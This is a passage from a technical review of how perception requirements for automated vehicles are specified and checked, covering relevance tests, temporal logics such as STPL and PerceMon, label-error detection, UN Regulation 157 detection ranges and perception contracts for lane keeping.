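Here v₁ is the car's speed, v₂ the speed of the vehicle ahead and t the car's reaction time. A is the greatest acceleration tyre grip allows, and b is the braking the car can guarantee. The formula assumes that the car accelerates at A for time t and then brakes at b, while the vehicle ahead brakes at A from the start.

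Mori and colleagues set t to 1.5 seconds, A to 10 m/s² and b to 7 m/s². If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the right-hand side is 45 + 11 + 145 − 45, or about 156 m. The usual two-second gap would be only 60 m. Most of the difference comes from assuming that the car accelerates at full grip during its reaction time, since the threshold would be about 64 m without that assumption.

The equations cover only highways, but the definition also works at a junction if one adds the road layout and the car's route. Suppose people drive on the right and the car is 20 m from the middle of a junction, travelling at 10 m/s with a green light. It needs about four seconds to clear it. Assume other drivers keep to their lanes and obey the signals, but pedestrians may step out at any time and can walk 6 m in those four seconds.

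| Road user | Car goes straight on | Car turns left |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the crossing beyond the junction | Counts: 1 m from the car's path | Does not count: 8 m from the path |
| Pedestrian at the crossing on the left-hand side road | Does not count: 10 m from the path | Counts: 1 m from the path |
| Oncoming car, 40 m from the junction at 10 m/s | Does not count: stays in its own lane | Counts: may arrive while the car is crossing its lane |
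| Car 15 m behind | Counts: could hit the car if it brakes hard | Counts, for the same reason |
| Car waiting at a red light on the right-hand side road | Does not count | Does not count |

The answers depend heavily on how other drivers may behave. If they can swerve or run a red light, the oncoming car and the waiting car count on both routes. Mori and colleagues make the stricter assumption that other vehicles may do anything physically possible, so their test would exclude few vehicles at a busy junction. They also consider every trajectory the automated car could take, because they want the test to work with any planner. A car that could still go straight or turn left must therefore perceive everyone who counts in either column.

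On highways the strict version gives very long distances. Mori and colleagues applied it to 348,000 vehicle positions from drone recordings of German highways. Vehicles ahead were relevant at up to about 250 m, and vehicles in other configurations at up to 400 m. Each recording covers only about 420 m of road, so it could hardly have shown a much longer distance. Because the relevant distance varied with the vehicles' relative motion, Mori and colleagues consider a fixed circle around the car unsuitable for highways. Common perception benchmarks choose objects by simpler rules. For example, nuScenes uses a fixed maximum distance for each class, and KITTI leaves out objects that appear too small in the image.

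Nobody has yet validated the test. Mori and colleagues suggest doing so by training a program to predict human driving, then hiding from it the vehicles that the test excludes as irrelevant. If the predictions became worse, the test would have excluded a vehicle that mattered to human drivers.

### Required performance by region

*Situation-Aware Environment Perception Using a Multi-Layer Attention Map* (Henning, Müller and colleagues, 2021) assigns a required level of performance to each region around the car, whereas a relevance test gives a yes or no for each object. The driving task, location and weather determine which layers of the map are active. One layer might cover all the road surface where other traffic is likely, and another the car's planned path. The software adds up the active layers, so a region covered by both needs better perception than a region covered by only one.

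The software then selects the combination of perception programs that uses the fewest resources while meeting the total performance requirement in every relevant region. For example, if the traffic layer assigns 1 to a stretch of road and the path layer assigns 2, the required performance there is 3. A camera detector with performance 2 and a radar detector with performance 1 would together be enough, so the software could switch off a more resource-intensive lidar detector. If no combination meets the requirement, the car can slow down, which lowers the requirement. The map shows this trade-off between speed and perception, which a fixed detection range leaves out.

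In a demonstration with real driving data, the method cut total processing time by 59 percent and, according to Henning and colleagues, kept the overall functionality. This result is more about computing effort than safety. The performance values came from expert judgement. The method also assumes that these values can be added, but two detectors that both miss people in dark clothing are no better at finding them together than either is alone.

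### Linking traffic law to the scene

Neither relevance nor required performance determines what the car should do about a bus with its stop arm out. To specify behaviour, *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) uses an ontology, a machine-readable description of concepts and their relations. The ontology connects provisions of German traffic law to features of a scene, and those features to the manoeuvres the car may perform.

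Salem and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian crossing. Blue signs and road markings identify the crossing, and a pedestrian who is about to use it has the right of way, so the car should stop. The case is less clear if the pedestrian crosses just outside the markings. Developers might reasonably assume that an adult will wait for the car, whereas a child might walk out believing the car has to stop. Salem and colleagues have developers record each such assumption with the rule it supports. If an assumption later proves false, they can trace which manoeuvres depended on it.

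Because the ontology uses formal logic, a program can also search it for contradictions. Such a search could have found the conflict in Waymo's school-bus fault, where one rule required the car to stay stopped for a bus and another required it to get out of the bus's way, but only if someone had entered both rules and recorded that a school bus is also a priority vehicle. Salem and colleagues have applied the method to two example scenarios, both under German law. It is a design-stage tool for developers and does not run in the car, so the car must still determine whether it is approaching a marked crossing.

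### The context must itself be perceived

Each of these methods has to establish the context before it can supply a requirement. While the car is driving, much of the information about context comes from the perception system, so the requirement on perception depends on perception already being right. If the camera software misses a school bus's extended stop arm, a program that checks whether the car stays stopped for the arm raises no alarm, just as the distance check passed when the pedestrian was missing from the object list.

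The problem does not arise in tests on recorded drives, where people can label the context afterwards. Mori and colleagues intend their relevance test for this use. The problem is more serious for an attention map that runs in the car. If the map wrongly marks a region as irrelevant, the software stops processing data from that region, which could have revealed the mistake.

A car can get some information about its context without recognising anything in an image. Liu and colleagues list maps, weather services, the car's own speed and work-zone beacons among the sources. The ODD that Waymo submitted to Californian regulators includes a map of the area where its cars may operate, and a car can compare its position with such a map. But a construction crew can close a lane inside that area overnight. Unless the crew or the road authority reports the closure, the car has to recognise it from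 cones and signs.

Engineers distinguish between detecting that a car is inside its operational design domain (ODD) and detecting that it has left. Habibullah and colleagues list both as challenges in their interview study. ODDs came up in all seven interviews, and 63 percent of participants discussed them. The interviews show that engineers find this detection difficult, but they don't provide a failure rate.

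Waymo's construction-zone records come closer to field evidence, whether or not closed work zones formally lie outside its ODD. They show that its cars entered closed work zones 13 times before the June update and at least three times after it. Even these figures do not give a failure rate, because they leave out the closures that the cars handled correctly. But they show that a software update written to detect construction zones, on a fleet of thousands of vehicles, did not eliminate the failure.

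A cautious designer could apply the strictest requirement whenever the context is uncertain. For a school bus, this means stopping until the software confirms that the signals are off. The car would then sometimes block traffic behind an empty parked bus, the kind of obstruction Waymo's other rule was meant to avoid. In Austin, the car did stop while it was unresolved whether the signals were on, and the precaution failed only when the remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

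### Inferring the rules at run time

In all the methods so far, people write the rules in advance. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that lets a robot infer the rules from its camera images. CORE uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. The robot receives only general guidance, such as to follow pedestrian social norms.

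The model names the things in the image that matter for safety and combines them with four spatial terms: on, near, around and between. It might mark the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe, or the area between the cones in a row. A second network finds these things in the image, and the software transfers the areas to a floor map with cells 20 cm wide. If three observations of a cell were safe and seven unsafe, the cell's estimated probability of being safe is 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the robot must stay out. A controller changes the planned movement as little as possible to keep the robot in the safe area.

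Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the tasks, the robot's ordinary controller steered it towards a violation, such as entering an area closed off by cones, and in the other half the planned route was safe.

| System | All tasks | Tasks with an unsafe route |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied by people | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 95.0% | 93.3% |
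| Rules written by a language model before the robot saw the site | 55.0% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 50.0% | 0% |

Obstacle avoidance alone failed every task with an unsafe route, much as Waymo's cars avoided hitting cones but still drove between them. The comparison with rules written in advance shows how much CORE gained from seeing the site. But the 60 trials covered only 12 different tasks, each run five times, so they include far less variety than 60 different tasks would. On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 86.6 percent of 30 trials, and most of its failures came from misidentifying things or misplacing them on the map.

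CORE also has a probabilistic guarantee that the robot will complete at least 90 percent of its journeys without entering an unsafe area. The guarantee depends on how reliably the model detects such areas, which Ravichandran and colleagues estimated from 100 images from their own test setting. It also assumes that the robot never discovers that it is already in an unsafe area. A car would violate this assumption if it recognised a lane closure only after passing the first cones.

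Speed makes this much harder for a car. The vision-language model took 4.1 seconds on average to produce its rules, and some of CORE's failures occurred because the correct rule arrived too late. In that time, a car travels 41 m at 10 m/s and 123 m at 30 m/s. Ravichandran and colleagues state that high-speed driving would need a more detailed model of the vehicle's motion and a more complex controller. CORE's rules also describe places but not times, so they cannot express that the car must wait until the bus retracts its stop arm. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest adding signal temporal logic, whose "until" operator could express this.

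None of the other models Ravichandran and colleagues tried was both faster than CORE's and as accurate. CORE's model, a version of Gemma 3, described unsafe areas correctly in 85 percent of cases on the 100 images. Qwen3-VL, which reasons at length before it answers, was correct in 73 percent and took 26.6 seconds on average. A smaller version of Gemma 3 took only 2.2 seconds but was correct in 67 percent. A car at 30 m/s travels 66 m even in that time.

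## What can be checked in perception output without the true scene?

A moving car can check its object list against earlier ones without knowing the true scene. If one list places a pedestrian 38 m ahead and the next, a tenth of a second later, places the same pedestrian 15 m ahead, at least one list is wrong. This check requires neither the pedestrian's true position nor a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

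Correct perception must satisfy rules of this kind, because objects do not jump, turn into other kinds of object, or vanish unless something hides them or they leave the sensors' range. A violation shows that there is an error, but often not which frame it is in. Even without a violation, the reports may all be wrong in the same way.

The rules also have to account for how quickly an object's class can change. Under Czarnecki and Salay's definition, a cyclist who gets off and pushes the bicycle becomes a pedestrian, so a change in an object's class is not always an error. But if the output changes from cyclist to pedestrian and back within a tenth of a second, it must be wrong.

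### Formulas for a changing list of objects

Signal temporal logic (STL) works with a fixed set of quantities, such as the car's speed and its distance to one object, but the number of objects in perception output changes from frame to frame. Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL), which Adel Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, handles this by letting a formula refer to every object in a frame, or to some object, and use its class, confidence and bounding box. A formula can also store the current time, so that a later part can compare the same object at two moments.

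A US patent on the method, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* (2023), gives the example of a car following a cyclist. If the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must still report that object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, in each of the next five frames. The inventors checked this requirement on detections from a neural network called SqueezeDet, using a recording from KITTI, a public dataset of drives around Karlsruhe. The detections violated the requirement because the network reported a pedestrian instead of the cyclist in frames 84 and 85.

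The inventors then relaxed the requirement to also accept a pedestrian, detected with confidence above 0.6, whose box is centred less than 40 pixels from the cyclist's earlier box. The recording satisfied this version. They intend it for cars whose prediction software can tolerate a temporary change of class, which Uber's software in Tempe could not.

TQTL's result is a number, like the robustness of an STL formula. If the confidence is 0.65 and the threshold is 0.6, the result is 0.05. Classes such as cyclist and pedestrian have no natural distance between them, so the right class counts as plus infinity and the wrong one as minus infinity. The cyclist requirement therefore gets the same value whether one frame is wrong or five. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) used TQTL to compare SqueezeDet with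 another detector, YOLO, and found TQTL informative even without correct labels.

TQTL cannot express whether two boxes overlap. Mohammad Hekmatnejad's 2021 doctoral thesis added this ability in spatio-temporal quality logic (STQL), which treats each box as a set of points, so a formula can intersect or merge boxes and measure the resulting area. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that checks STQL formulas as frames arrive. Spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL; Hekmatnejad and colleagues, 2022, journal version 2024) can also combine an object's regions from several frames. It works in three dimensions too, so a formula can require, for example, that every box in the lidar data contain at least one lidar point.

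### Six frames in STPL

Hekmatnejad and colleagues demonstrate STPL on SqueezeDet's output for six KITTI frames, 0.04 seconds apart. They numbered the objects by hand and note that some numbers are wrong. Each cell in the table below gives the class, the confidence, and the left and right edges of the box in pixels. The table leaves out object 1, a car in all six frames, and object 5, a pedestrian who appears only in frame 3.

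| Frame | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyclist 0.75, 479–690 | Pedestrian 0.63, 522–632 | Pedestrian 0.64, 861–954 |
| 1 | Cyclist 0.57, 493–699 | Pedestrian 0.64, 877–972 | None |
| 2 | Pedestrian 0.65, 511–724 | Pedestrian 0.64, 911–1001 | None |
| 3 | Cyclist 0.59, 493–705 | Pedestrian 0.72, 541–649 | Car 0.58, 926–1004 |
| 4 | Pedestrian 0.80, 551–658 | None | None |
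| 5 | Cyclist 0.62, 506–695 | Pedestrian 0.68, 552–669 | None |

STPL formulas select objects with quantifiers. "∀a" means that the rest of the formula must hold for every object in the frame, and "∃a" that it must hold for at least one. The functions C(a) and P(a) look up an object's class and confidence. For example, this formula requires some frame to contain two different objects of the same class:

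`F ∃a ∃b: ( a ≠ b  and  C(a) = C(b) )`

It is true here, because objects 3 and 4 are both pedestrians in frame 0.

A formula has to store a frame to compare it with later ones. "∀a@x" selects each object and stores the current frame as x. P(a) then means the object's confidence in frame x, even where the formula refers to a later frame. If b is the object with the same number in the later frame, P(b) is its confidence there. One published requirement uses this to limit a fall in confidence to 10 percent within two seconds, with an exception for low frame rates. Object 2 violates it in frame 1, where its confidence is 0.57, less than 90 percent of its earlier confidence (0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675).

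Formulas can also intersect regions: if σ(a) is the region of object a, then σ(a) ⊓ σ(b) is the part it shares with the region of object b. For object 2, the overlap between its boxes in frames 0 and 1 covers about 91 percent of the later box, as one would expect after 0.04 seconds. Object 3's boxes are 245 pixels apart, much farther than a pedestrian could move in that time. In frame 1, the number 3 almost certainly refers to the person who was object 4 in frame 0. Object 3's class is "pedestrian" throughout, so checking classes alone would miss the switch.

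### A class within one second, and no change afterwards

The paper's main example requires every new object to receive a class within one second and then keep it until the object disappears. Slightly simplified, the published formula is:

```
G ∀a@x:
    [ C(a) = none  ⇒  F ( now − x ≤ 1 s  and  G ∃b: (b = a  and  C(b) ≠ none) ) ]
and [ C(a) ≠ none  ⇒  G ∀b: (b = a  ⇒  C(b) = C(a)) ]
```

Here "b = a" means the two entries have the same number. The first bracket covers objects without a class. From some moment within a second of x, such an object must always have one. The second bracket covers objects that already have a class and requires every later entry with the same number to have the same class.

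The first bracket is stricter than the requirement as worded. "G ∃b" requires an entry with that number in every later frame, so a car that is unclassified at first and later drives out of view violates the formula, although its class never changed. Replacing this part with "G ∀b: (b = a ⇒ C(b) ≠ none)" corrects the error because the new condition applies only while the object is in the list.

In the six frames, SqueezeDet immediately gives every object a class, so there is nothing to check under the first bracket. Object 2 violates the second bracket in frame 2, when its class changes from cyclist to pedestrian. Object 4 also violates it, because it is classified as a pedestrian in frame 0 and a car in frame 3.

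Object 2 is labeled a pedestrian in frames 2 and 4, seemingly for different reasons. In frame 2 its box is 213 pixels wide, about as wide as the cyclist's box in the other frames, so the network probably misclassified the cyclist. In frame 4 its box is 107 pixels wide and closely matches object 3's boxes in frames 3 and 5, so the object probably has the wrong number. The list for frame 4 contains no cyclist. The formula detects a change of class in both cases.

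Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a weaker version for perception systems that cannot meet this requirement, in which an object needs the correct class in at least four out of five frames. Without the true scene, a program can check that an object has the same class in at least four of any five consecutive frames, but not whether that class is correct. STPL has no operator for counting frames, so the formula has to list the five ways of choosing four frames and join them with "or".

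Object 2 also fails this version. The network classifies it as a cyclist in three of frames 0 to 4 and in three of frames 1 to 5. The object would have passed if the network's only error had been in frame 2.

The weaker version still forbids a permanent change. If an object is classified as a cyclist for ten frames and then as a pedestrian for ten, some five consecutive frames contain three of one class and two of the other. But the weaker version allows an error in every fifth frame indefinitely, which at 25 frames a second means five wrong classifications each second. Prediction software that discards an object's history whenever its class changes would never have more than four frames of history.

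### The cost of checking

No known algorithm can check every STPL formula in polynomial time. STPL includes an older logic for which checking is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Much of the difficulty comes from formulas that store one frame, then another, and refer to both, because a program may have to try many combinations of frames.

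Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore concentrate on formulas that, after storing a second frame within the scope of a first, never refer back to the first frame or to an object stored with it. Their algorithm checks these formulas in polynomial time if the number of object variables is fixed and the program stores regions in a suitable data structure. The class requirement qualifies because it stores only x. The restriction excludes a rule that an object leaving the image on the right may only come back from the right, because the formula must compare two stored boxes to tell which way the object was moving.

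The upper limit on running time still grows quickly, in proportion to nᵏ × L², where n is the largest number of objects in a frame, k is the number of object variables in use at once and L is the number of frames. With 20 objects and three variables, there are 20³ = 8,000 combinations of objects. The times below, in seconds, were measured on a laptop processor with recordings from Berkeley DeepDrive, another driving dataset.

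| Requirement | Object variables | 25 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every object stays inside a given area | 1 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Some object moves right in the next frame | 2 | 0.13 | 11.3 |
| No box ever moves (compares stored boxes) | 2 | 1.25 | 63.5 |
| No box ever moves (compares combined regions) | 1 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| An object that vanishes was hidden by another | 3 | 2.2 | 46.9 |

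The wording of a formula can affect how long it takes to check. One version of "no box ever moves" compares each stored box with every later one. The other requires the area that an object occupies in all frames to equal the area that it occupies in at least one frame. For 200 frames, the second version is about 360 times as fast.

Checking also takes longer in crowded scenes. In artificial data with 25 frames, which would be one second of driving at 25 frames a second, checking the rule about vanishing objects took 0.06 seconds with 5 objects per frame and 20 seconds with 40. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest first searching large datasets for relevant passages with spatial regular expressions, a simpler language that is faster but lacks quantifiers over object data. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) develops that language. *Spatio-Temporal Grounding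 of Large Language Models from Perception Streams* (2026) applies it to object annotations to help language models with questions that combine positions and the order of events.

Checks during driving are affordable if the formulas look back only a frame or two. Balakrishnan and colleagues connected PerceMon to the driving simulator CARLA, to the detector YOLO and to a tracker that numbers the objects automatically. They simulated a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset and a partly hidden pedestrian who suddenly steps out, and checked two rules:

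- If an object has confidence above 0.8 and is away from the edges of the image, it must also have been in the previous frame, with confidence above 0.7.
- Each object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30 percent.

With an average of two objects, each rule took about 7 microseconds per frame. With ten objects, the two rules took 0.54 and 0.63 milliseconds, still far less than the 100 milliseconds between Autoware's successive lists. PerceMon is therefore fast enough for simple scenes, but the published results include only these computing times, not how many perception errors it found or how many of its alarms were false.

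Rules about the future cause a delay that a faster computer cannot remove. If a rule gives a new object one second to receive a class, the program may have to wait that long before it can report a violation, and a car at 10 m/s travels 10 m in that time. PerceMon's two rules avoid this delay because they compare the current frame with the previous one.

### Errors in the labels

The same rules can check human labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used the rule that an object that is not at the edge of the image may disappear only if another object hides it. They checked the label "largely occluded" in the 21 recordings of KITTI's tracking benchmark and found inconsistencies in 17. In one recording of 390 images, their program took less than two seconds to find three frames in which a car's label changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" inconsistently with the other labels.

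The rule can also raise false alarms, because it only checks whether a labelled object could have hidden the vanished one. It would wrongly flag a car that disappears behind an unlabelled wall or hedge. The 17 recordings are therefore those in which the program flagged possible errors, and the paper gives no count of labels that a person confirmed as wrong.

Lidar data allows other checks. In the nuScenes dataset, Hekmatnejad and colleagues found a car that is visible to the camera in two consecutive frames but labelled only in the second. It had no lidar points in the first. The omission violates a rule that an approaching car must also appear in the previous frame, farther away. In another recording, a hidden car keeps its box for two frames with no lidar points inside. This could be a labelling error, but a tracker may also keep a hidden car in the list by design, as Autoware's does by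 extrapolation. The designers have to decide which behaviour they want before they can write the rule.

Later work also checks labels for consistency without using these logics. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) describes a dataset whose makers wrote "commonsense" requirements before labelling began, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026) presents nine such checks for railway data, one of which finds a connecting track that starts and ends on the same track. A person reviewed the errors the checks flagged to measure the checks' precision.

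Checking labels against physical motion has revealed the most serious label errors so far. A sensor sweep takes time, and a car travelling at 25 m/s moves 2.5 m in a tenth of a second, so different parts of one sweep can show the car in different places. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adjusts the labelled 3D boxes until they follow physically possible paths and agree with the sensor data. In the public datasets Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes and in a private one, some original boxes were up to 2.5 m out of place, with the largest errors on fast-moving objects. Correcting the labels changed benchmark results by more than the typical improvement from a new state-of-the-art method. Some published rankings of perception systems may therefore reflect label errors as much as real differences.

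### Errors that leave no contradiction

A perception system that reports nothing for an entire drive satisfies every rule that begins "for every object". So does one that reports a pedestrian as a vehicle from the first frame to the last, if the box moves smoothly. According to *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (2025), most of these logics rely on the perception system's own labels, confidences and object numbers. They can therefore detect a change in an error more easily than the error itself. In the Tempe crash, checking the rule against changing class would have detected a violation 5.2 seconds before impact, but it would have detected none if the software had classified the woman as a vehicle throughout.

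If a recording contains both the perception output and the true scene, an STPL formula can also compare them and limit how often and under what conditions they may differ. But this requires correct labels and cannot be done while the car is driving.

Other monitors use evidence outside the object list. *TRIM* (2026) uses a trained program that reads the internal activity of a lidar or camera network over several frames and estimates whether its three-dimensional detections are wrong. Such a program could in principle detect an error even when the output is steady. In tests, however, the best version had a false-alarm rate of 50 percent when it had to catch 80 percent of the errors, and 76 percent when it had to catch 95 percent. These rates would be far too high if each alarm made the car brake.

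*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) checks conditions on whole camera images instead of objects. A second, pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image, and a condition holds if these numbers are close enough to those of chosen example images. Temporal operators combine these conditions over time. The result no longer depends on classes and object numbers, but it does depend on whether the second network places images with the same meaning close together.

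### Which object is which?

The class requirement and PerceMon's two rules all assume that an object keeps its number. In the TQTL experiment on KITTI, people matched the objects by hand. A tracker has to match them automatically, and when it makes a mistake, the monitor may report it as a classifier's error, as in frame 4 above, or miss it. The overlap rule does not catch the mistake in frame 4, because the smaller box lies completely inside object 2's previous box.

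Instead of relying on the numbers, Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose that a formula can treat two entries as the same object if their boxes overlap and their classes agree. If the frame rate is high enough, an object's box always overlaps its previous one, so the formula still covers the right object, along with some wrong ones. The formula also takes more work to check because the program must retrieve the stored boxes and intersect them.

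The substitute does not work for the class requirement in this form, because it treats entries as the same object only if their classes match, so no object can ever change class. Engineers would have to match entries by overlap alone. But in frame 0, object 3's box lies inside the cyclist's box, so the formula would match a pedestrian with a cyclist and register a change of class even if both entries were correct. A full solution would assign probabilities to the possible matches, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues leave this outside STPL.

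### Where do the thresholds come from?

PerceMon's first rule applies only to objects with confidence above 0.8, so it would not have applied to any person in the six KITTI frames, where no cyclist or pedestrian scores more than 0.80. A detector could satisfy the rule by never reporting a confidence above 0.8. Lowering the threshold would cover more objects, but also more of the weak detections that appear and disappear.

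These logics treat confidence as a number to compare with a threshold. Of the objects reported with confidence 0.8, 95 percent might exist for one detector and 60 percent for another, but the formula treats both detectors the same way.

Thresholds for distance and overlap can at least be derived from motion. Suppose a pedestrian 0.6 m wide runs across the view of a stationary car at 5 m/s. At ten frames a second, the pedestrian moves 0.5 m between frames, so the boxes overlap by only 17 percent and violate the 30 percent rule, even if perception is perfect. At 25 frames a second, the overlap is 67 percent. The 40-pixel limit in the relaxed cyclist requirement has a similar problem, because the physical distance it allows depends on how far away the object is. If one metre spans 70 pixels at a distance of 10 m, then 40 pixels correspond to about 0.6 m at that distance and 2.3 m at 40 m, where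 a detection accepted as the same object could easily be a different person.

Engineers also have to test the formulas themselves. As printed, PerceMon's overlap rule requires some object b in the previous frame such that, if b has the same number as a, their boxes overlap. Any object with a different number meets this condition because the "if" part is false. The formula therefore cannot fail when the previous frame contains two or more objects, as most frames in the experiment probably did. Changing "some object b" to "every object b" corrects it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that STPL formulas are difficult even for experts. Some of the same researchers have developed PyFoReL, a Python-like language that lets engineers assemble formulas from smaller parts, but a formula can be valid STPL and still express the wrong requirement.

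How long a wrong class is acceptable depends on the software that uses the class, as the Tempe crash showed, so it can't be calculated from motion or frame rate. CPS-VO's *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a summary of the research project behind STPL, lists the acceptable number of frames among the project's motivating questions.

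## How is a requirement on the car turned into one on perception?

Engineers start with a requirement on the whole car, such as stopping before it reaches a stationary object, and work backwards to a requirement on perception. The acceptable number of frames with a wrong or missing class depends on how much time the car has before it must act. For braking, engineers can calculate this time from the car's speed.

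### From braking distance to detection range

A car travelling at speed v covers vt during a delay t, then another v²/(2b) while braking at a deceleration b. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), it covers 8.3 m during a 0.5-second delay and 27.8 m while braking at 5 m/s², so it needs about 36 m to stop. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 55 m.

The object has to be in the object list before the delay begins. Suppose the software reacts only after it has detected an object in five consecutive frames, so that one false detection doesn't make the car brake. At ten frames a second, this confirmation takes up to half a second, counting the wait for the first frame, and the car travels another 8.3 m. The required detection range is therefore:

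`range ≥ v × (confirmation time + delay) + v²/2b`

| Road | Deceleration | Distance needed to stop | Detection range with five-frame confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 m/s² | 36 m | 44 m |
| Slippery | 3 m/s² | 55 m | 63 m |

A test can check this requirement, which also shows how much distance each design choice saves or loses. Confirming over three frames instead of five would save 3.3 m. If the detector misses the object in the fourth frame and the count starts again, the car loses 6.7 m.

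### The range in UN Regulation No. 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a requirement of this kind for automated lane keeping systems. These systems control steering and speed on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The manufacturer must declare a forward detection range that is at least the minimum for the system's top speed. That minimum is based on an assumed deceleration of 5 m/s², which is also used to derive the last two columns below.

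| Top speed | Minimum detection range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left before braking must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

The summaries of four later supplements in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) mention no change to these ranges.

At 60 km/h, the minimum of 46 m is slightly more than the 44 m calculated above. At the higher speeds, half a second is enough for the delay but not for the confirmation as well. The half second does not need to cover both, because the regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal. The software must therefore have confirmed the object by the time it is that far away. With five-frame confirmation, the software must first detect the object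 about 54 m away at 60 km/h and 168 m away at 130 km/h.

The regulation acknowledges that a car cannot achieve these ranges and this deceleration everywhere, for example on slippery roads. Where it cannot, the system must adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking ability. With a range of 46 m, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², a car would have to slow from 60 to about 55 km/h. The manufacturer must also show that wear and ageing will not reduce the detection range below the minimum during the vehicle's lifetime.

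An independent technical service checks the declared range in track tests. According to Hoss and colleagues, these tests should include small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edges of the required field of view. But the definition does not specify how often the system must recognise a target for recognition to count as reliable.

A newer UN regulation covers automated driving systems more generally. It requires them to drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). According to a March 2026 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, its drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence, than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Under this approach, manufacturers have to derive and defend more of the numbers themselves.

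### What the ISO standards leave to developers

ISO 21448 is one of two international documents that cover how to derive perception requirements from requirements on the car. It concerns the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise without any component breaking. For example, a camera may work as designed while its software misses a pedestrian in fog. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and one way is to change the performance requirements for sensors.

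ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the automotive safety standards to machine learning. It assumes that developers have already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) points out that the earlier standards lack this step. ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's risk down in this way for cars that drive without constant human supervision, but is vague about how. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) concludes that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a traceable link between vehicle safety and AI component safety but gives no specific method for making one.

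Werling and colleagues describe the safety process behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. One example requirement is to detect a pedestrian within 50 m with a position error of at most 1 m along the road. They note that no current perception system can meet this every time, and that intensive testing will always find violations. A complete derivation must therefore also set how often errors are acceptable, which requires the probabilistic methods of the next section.

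### A perception contract for lane keeping

A detection range does not limit how wrong the reported position may be. A perception contract can, and it also links the limit to a proof that the vehicle is safe. For every true state of the vehicle, the contract gives a set of outputs that perception may report. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

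```
Conformance:  for all x in X and e in E,  o(x, e) is in M(x)
Correctness:  the vehicle meets its requirement R
              whichever values in M(x) it receives
```

Here x is the true state, such as the vehicle's position, and e is the environment, such as the lighting. The perception module o outputs o(x, e), and M(x) is the set of allowed outputs. X and E contain the states and environments that the contract covers. To prove correctness, engineers replace the neural network with M(x). The proof then involves neither images nor the network, which matters because the perception software in Li and colleagues' experiments is far too complex for tools that verify neural networks.

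A car keeping to its lane shows how this works. Suppose the lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 1.9 m wide, so that the car stays inside the lane as long as its centre is within 0.8 m of the lane's centre. Let x be the true offset, positive to the right, and y the offset that the camera software reports. At each step, the controller moves the car back by half the reported offset, while wind and bends push it by up to 0.1 m in either direction:

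`next x = x − 0.5y + w,   with w between −0.1 and 0.1`

Now let M(x) contain every value within ε of the true offset. In the worst case, the car is 0.8 m from the centre, the software underestimates this by ε and the wind pushes outwards. The next offset is then 0.8 − 0.5(0.8 − ε) + 0.1 = 0.5 + 0.5ε. This is at most 0.8 if ε is at most 0.6.

The contract therefore requires the reported offset to be within 0.6 m of the true one whenever the car is inside the lane. The proof covers every sequence of errors up to that size, including the most harmful one.

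The equation also permits a wider contract. The car stays inside the lane exactly when y is between 2x − 1.4 and 2x + 1.4, so at the right-hand edge, where x is 0.8, the software may report anything from 0.2 to 3.0 m. Unlike a single limit on the size of the error, this contract lets the software overestimate the offset by 2.2 m but underestimate it by only 0.6 m, because overestimation steers the car back into the lane and underestimation leaves it near the edge.

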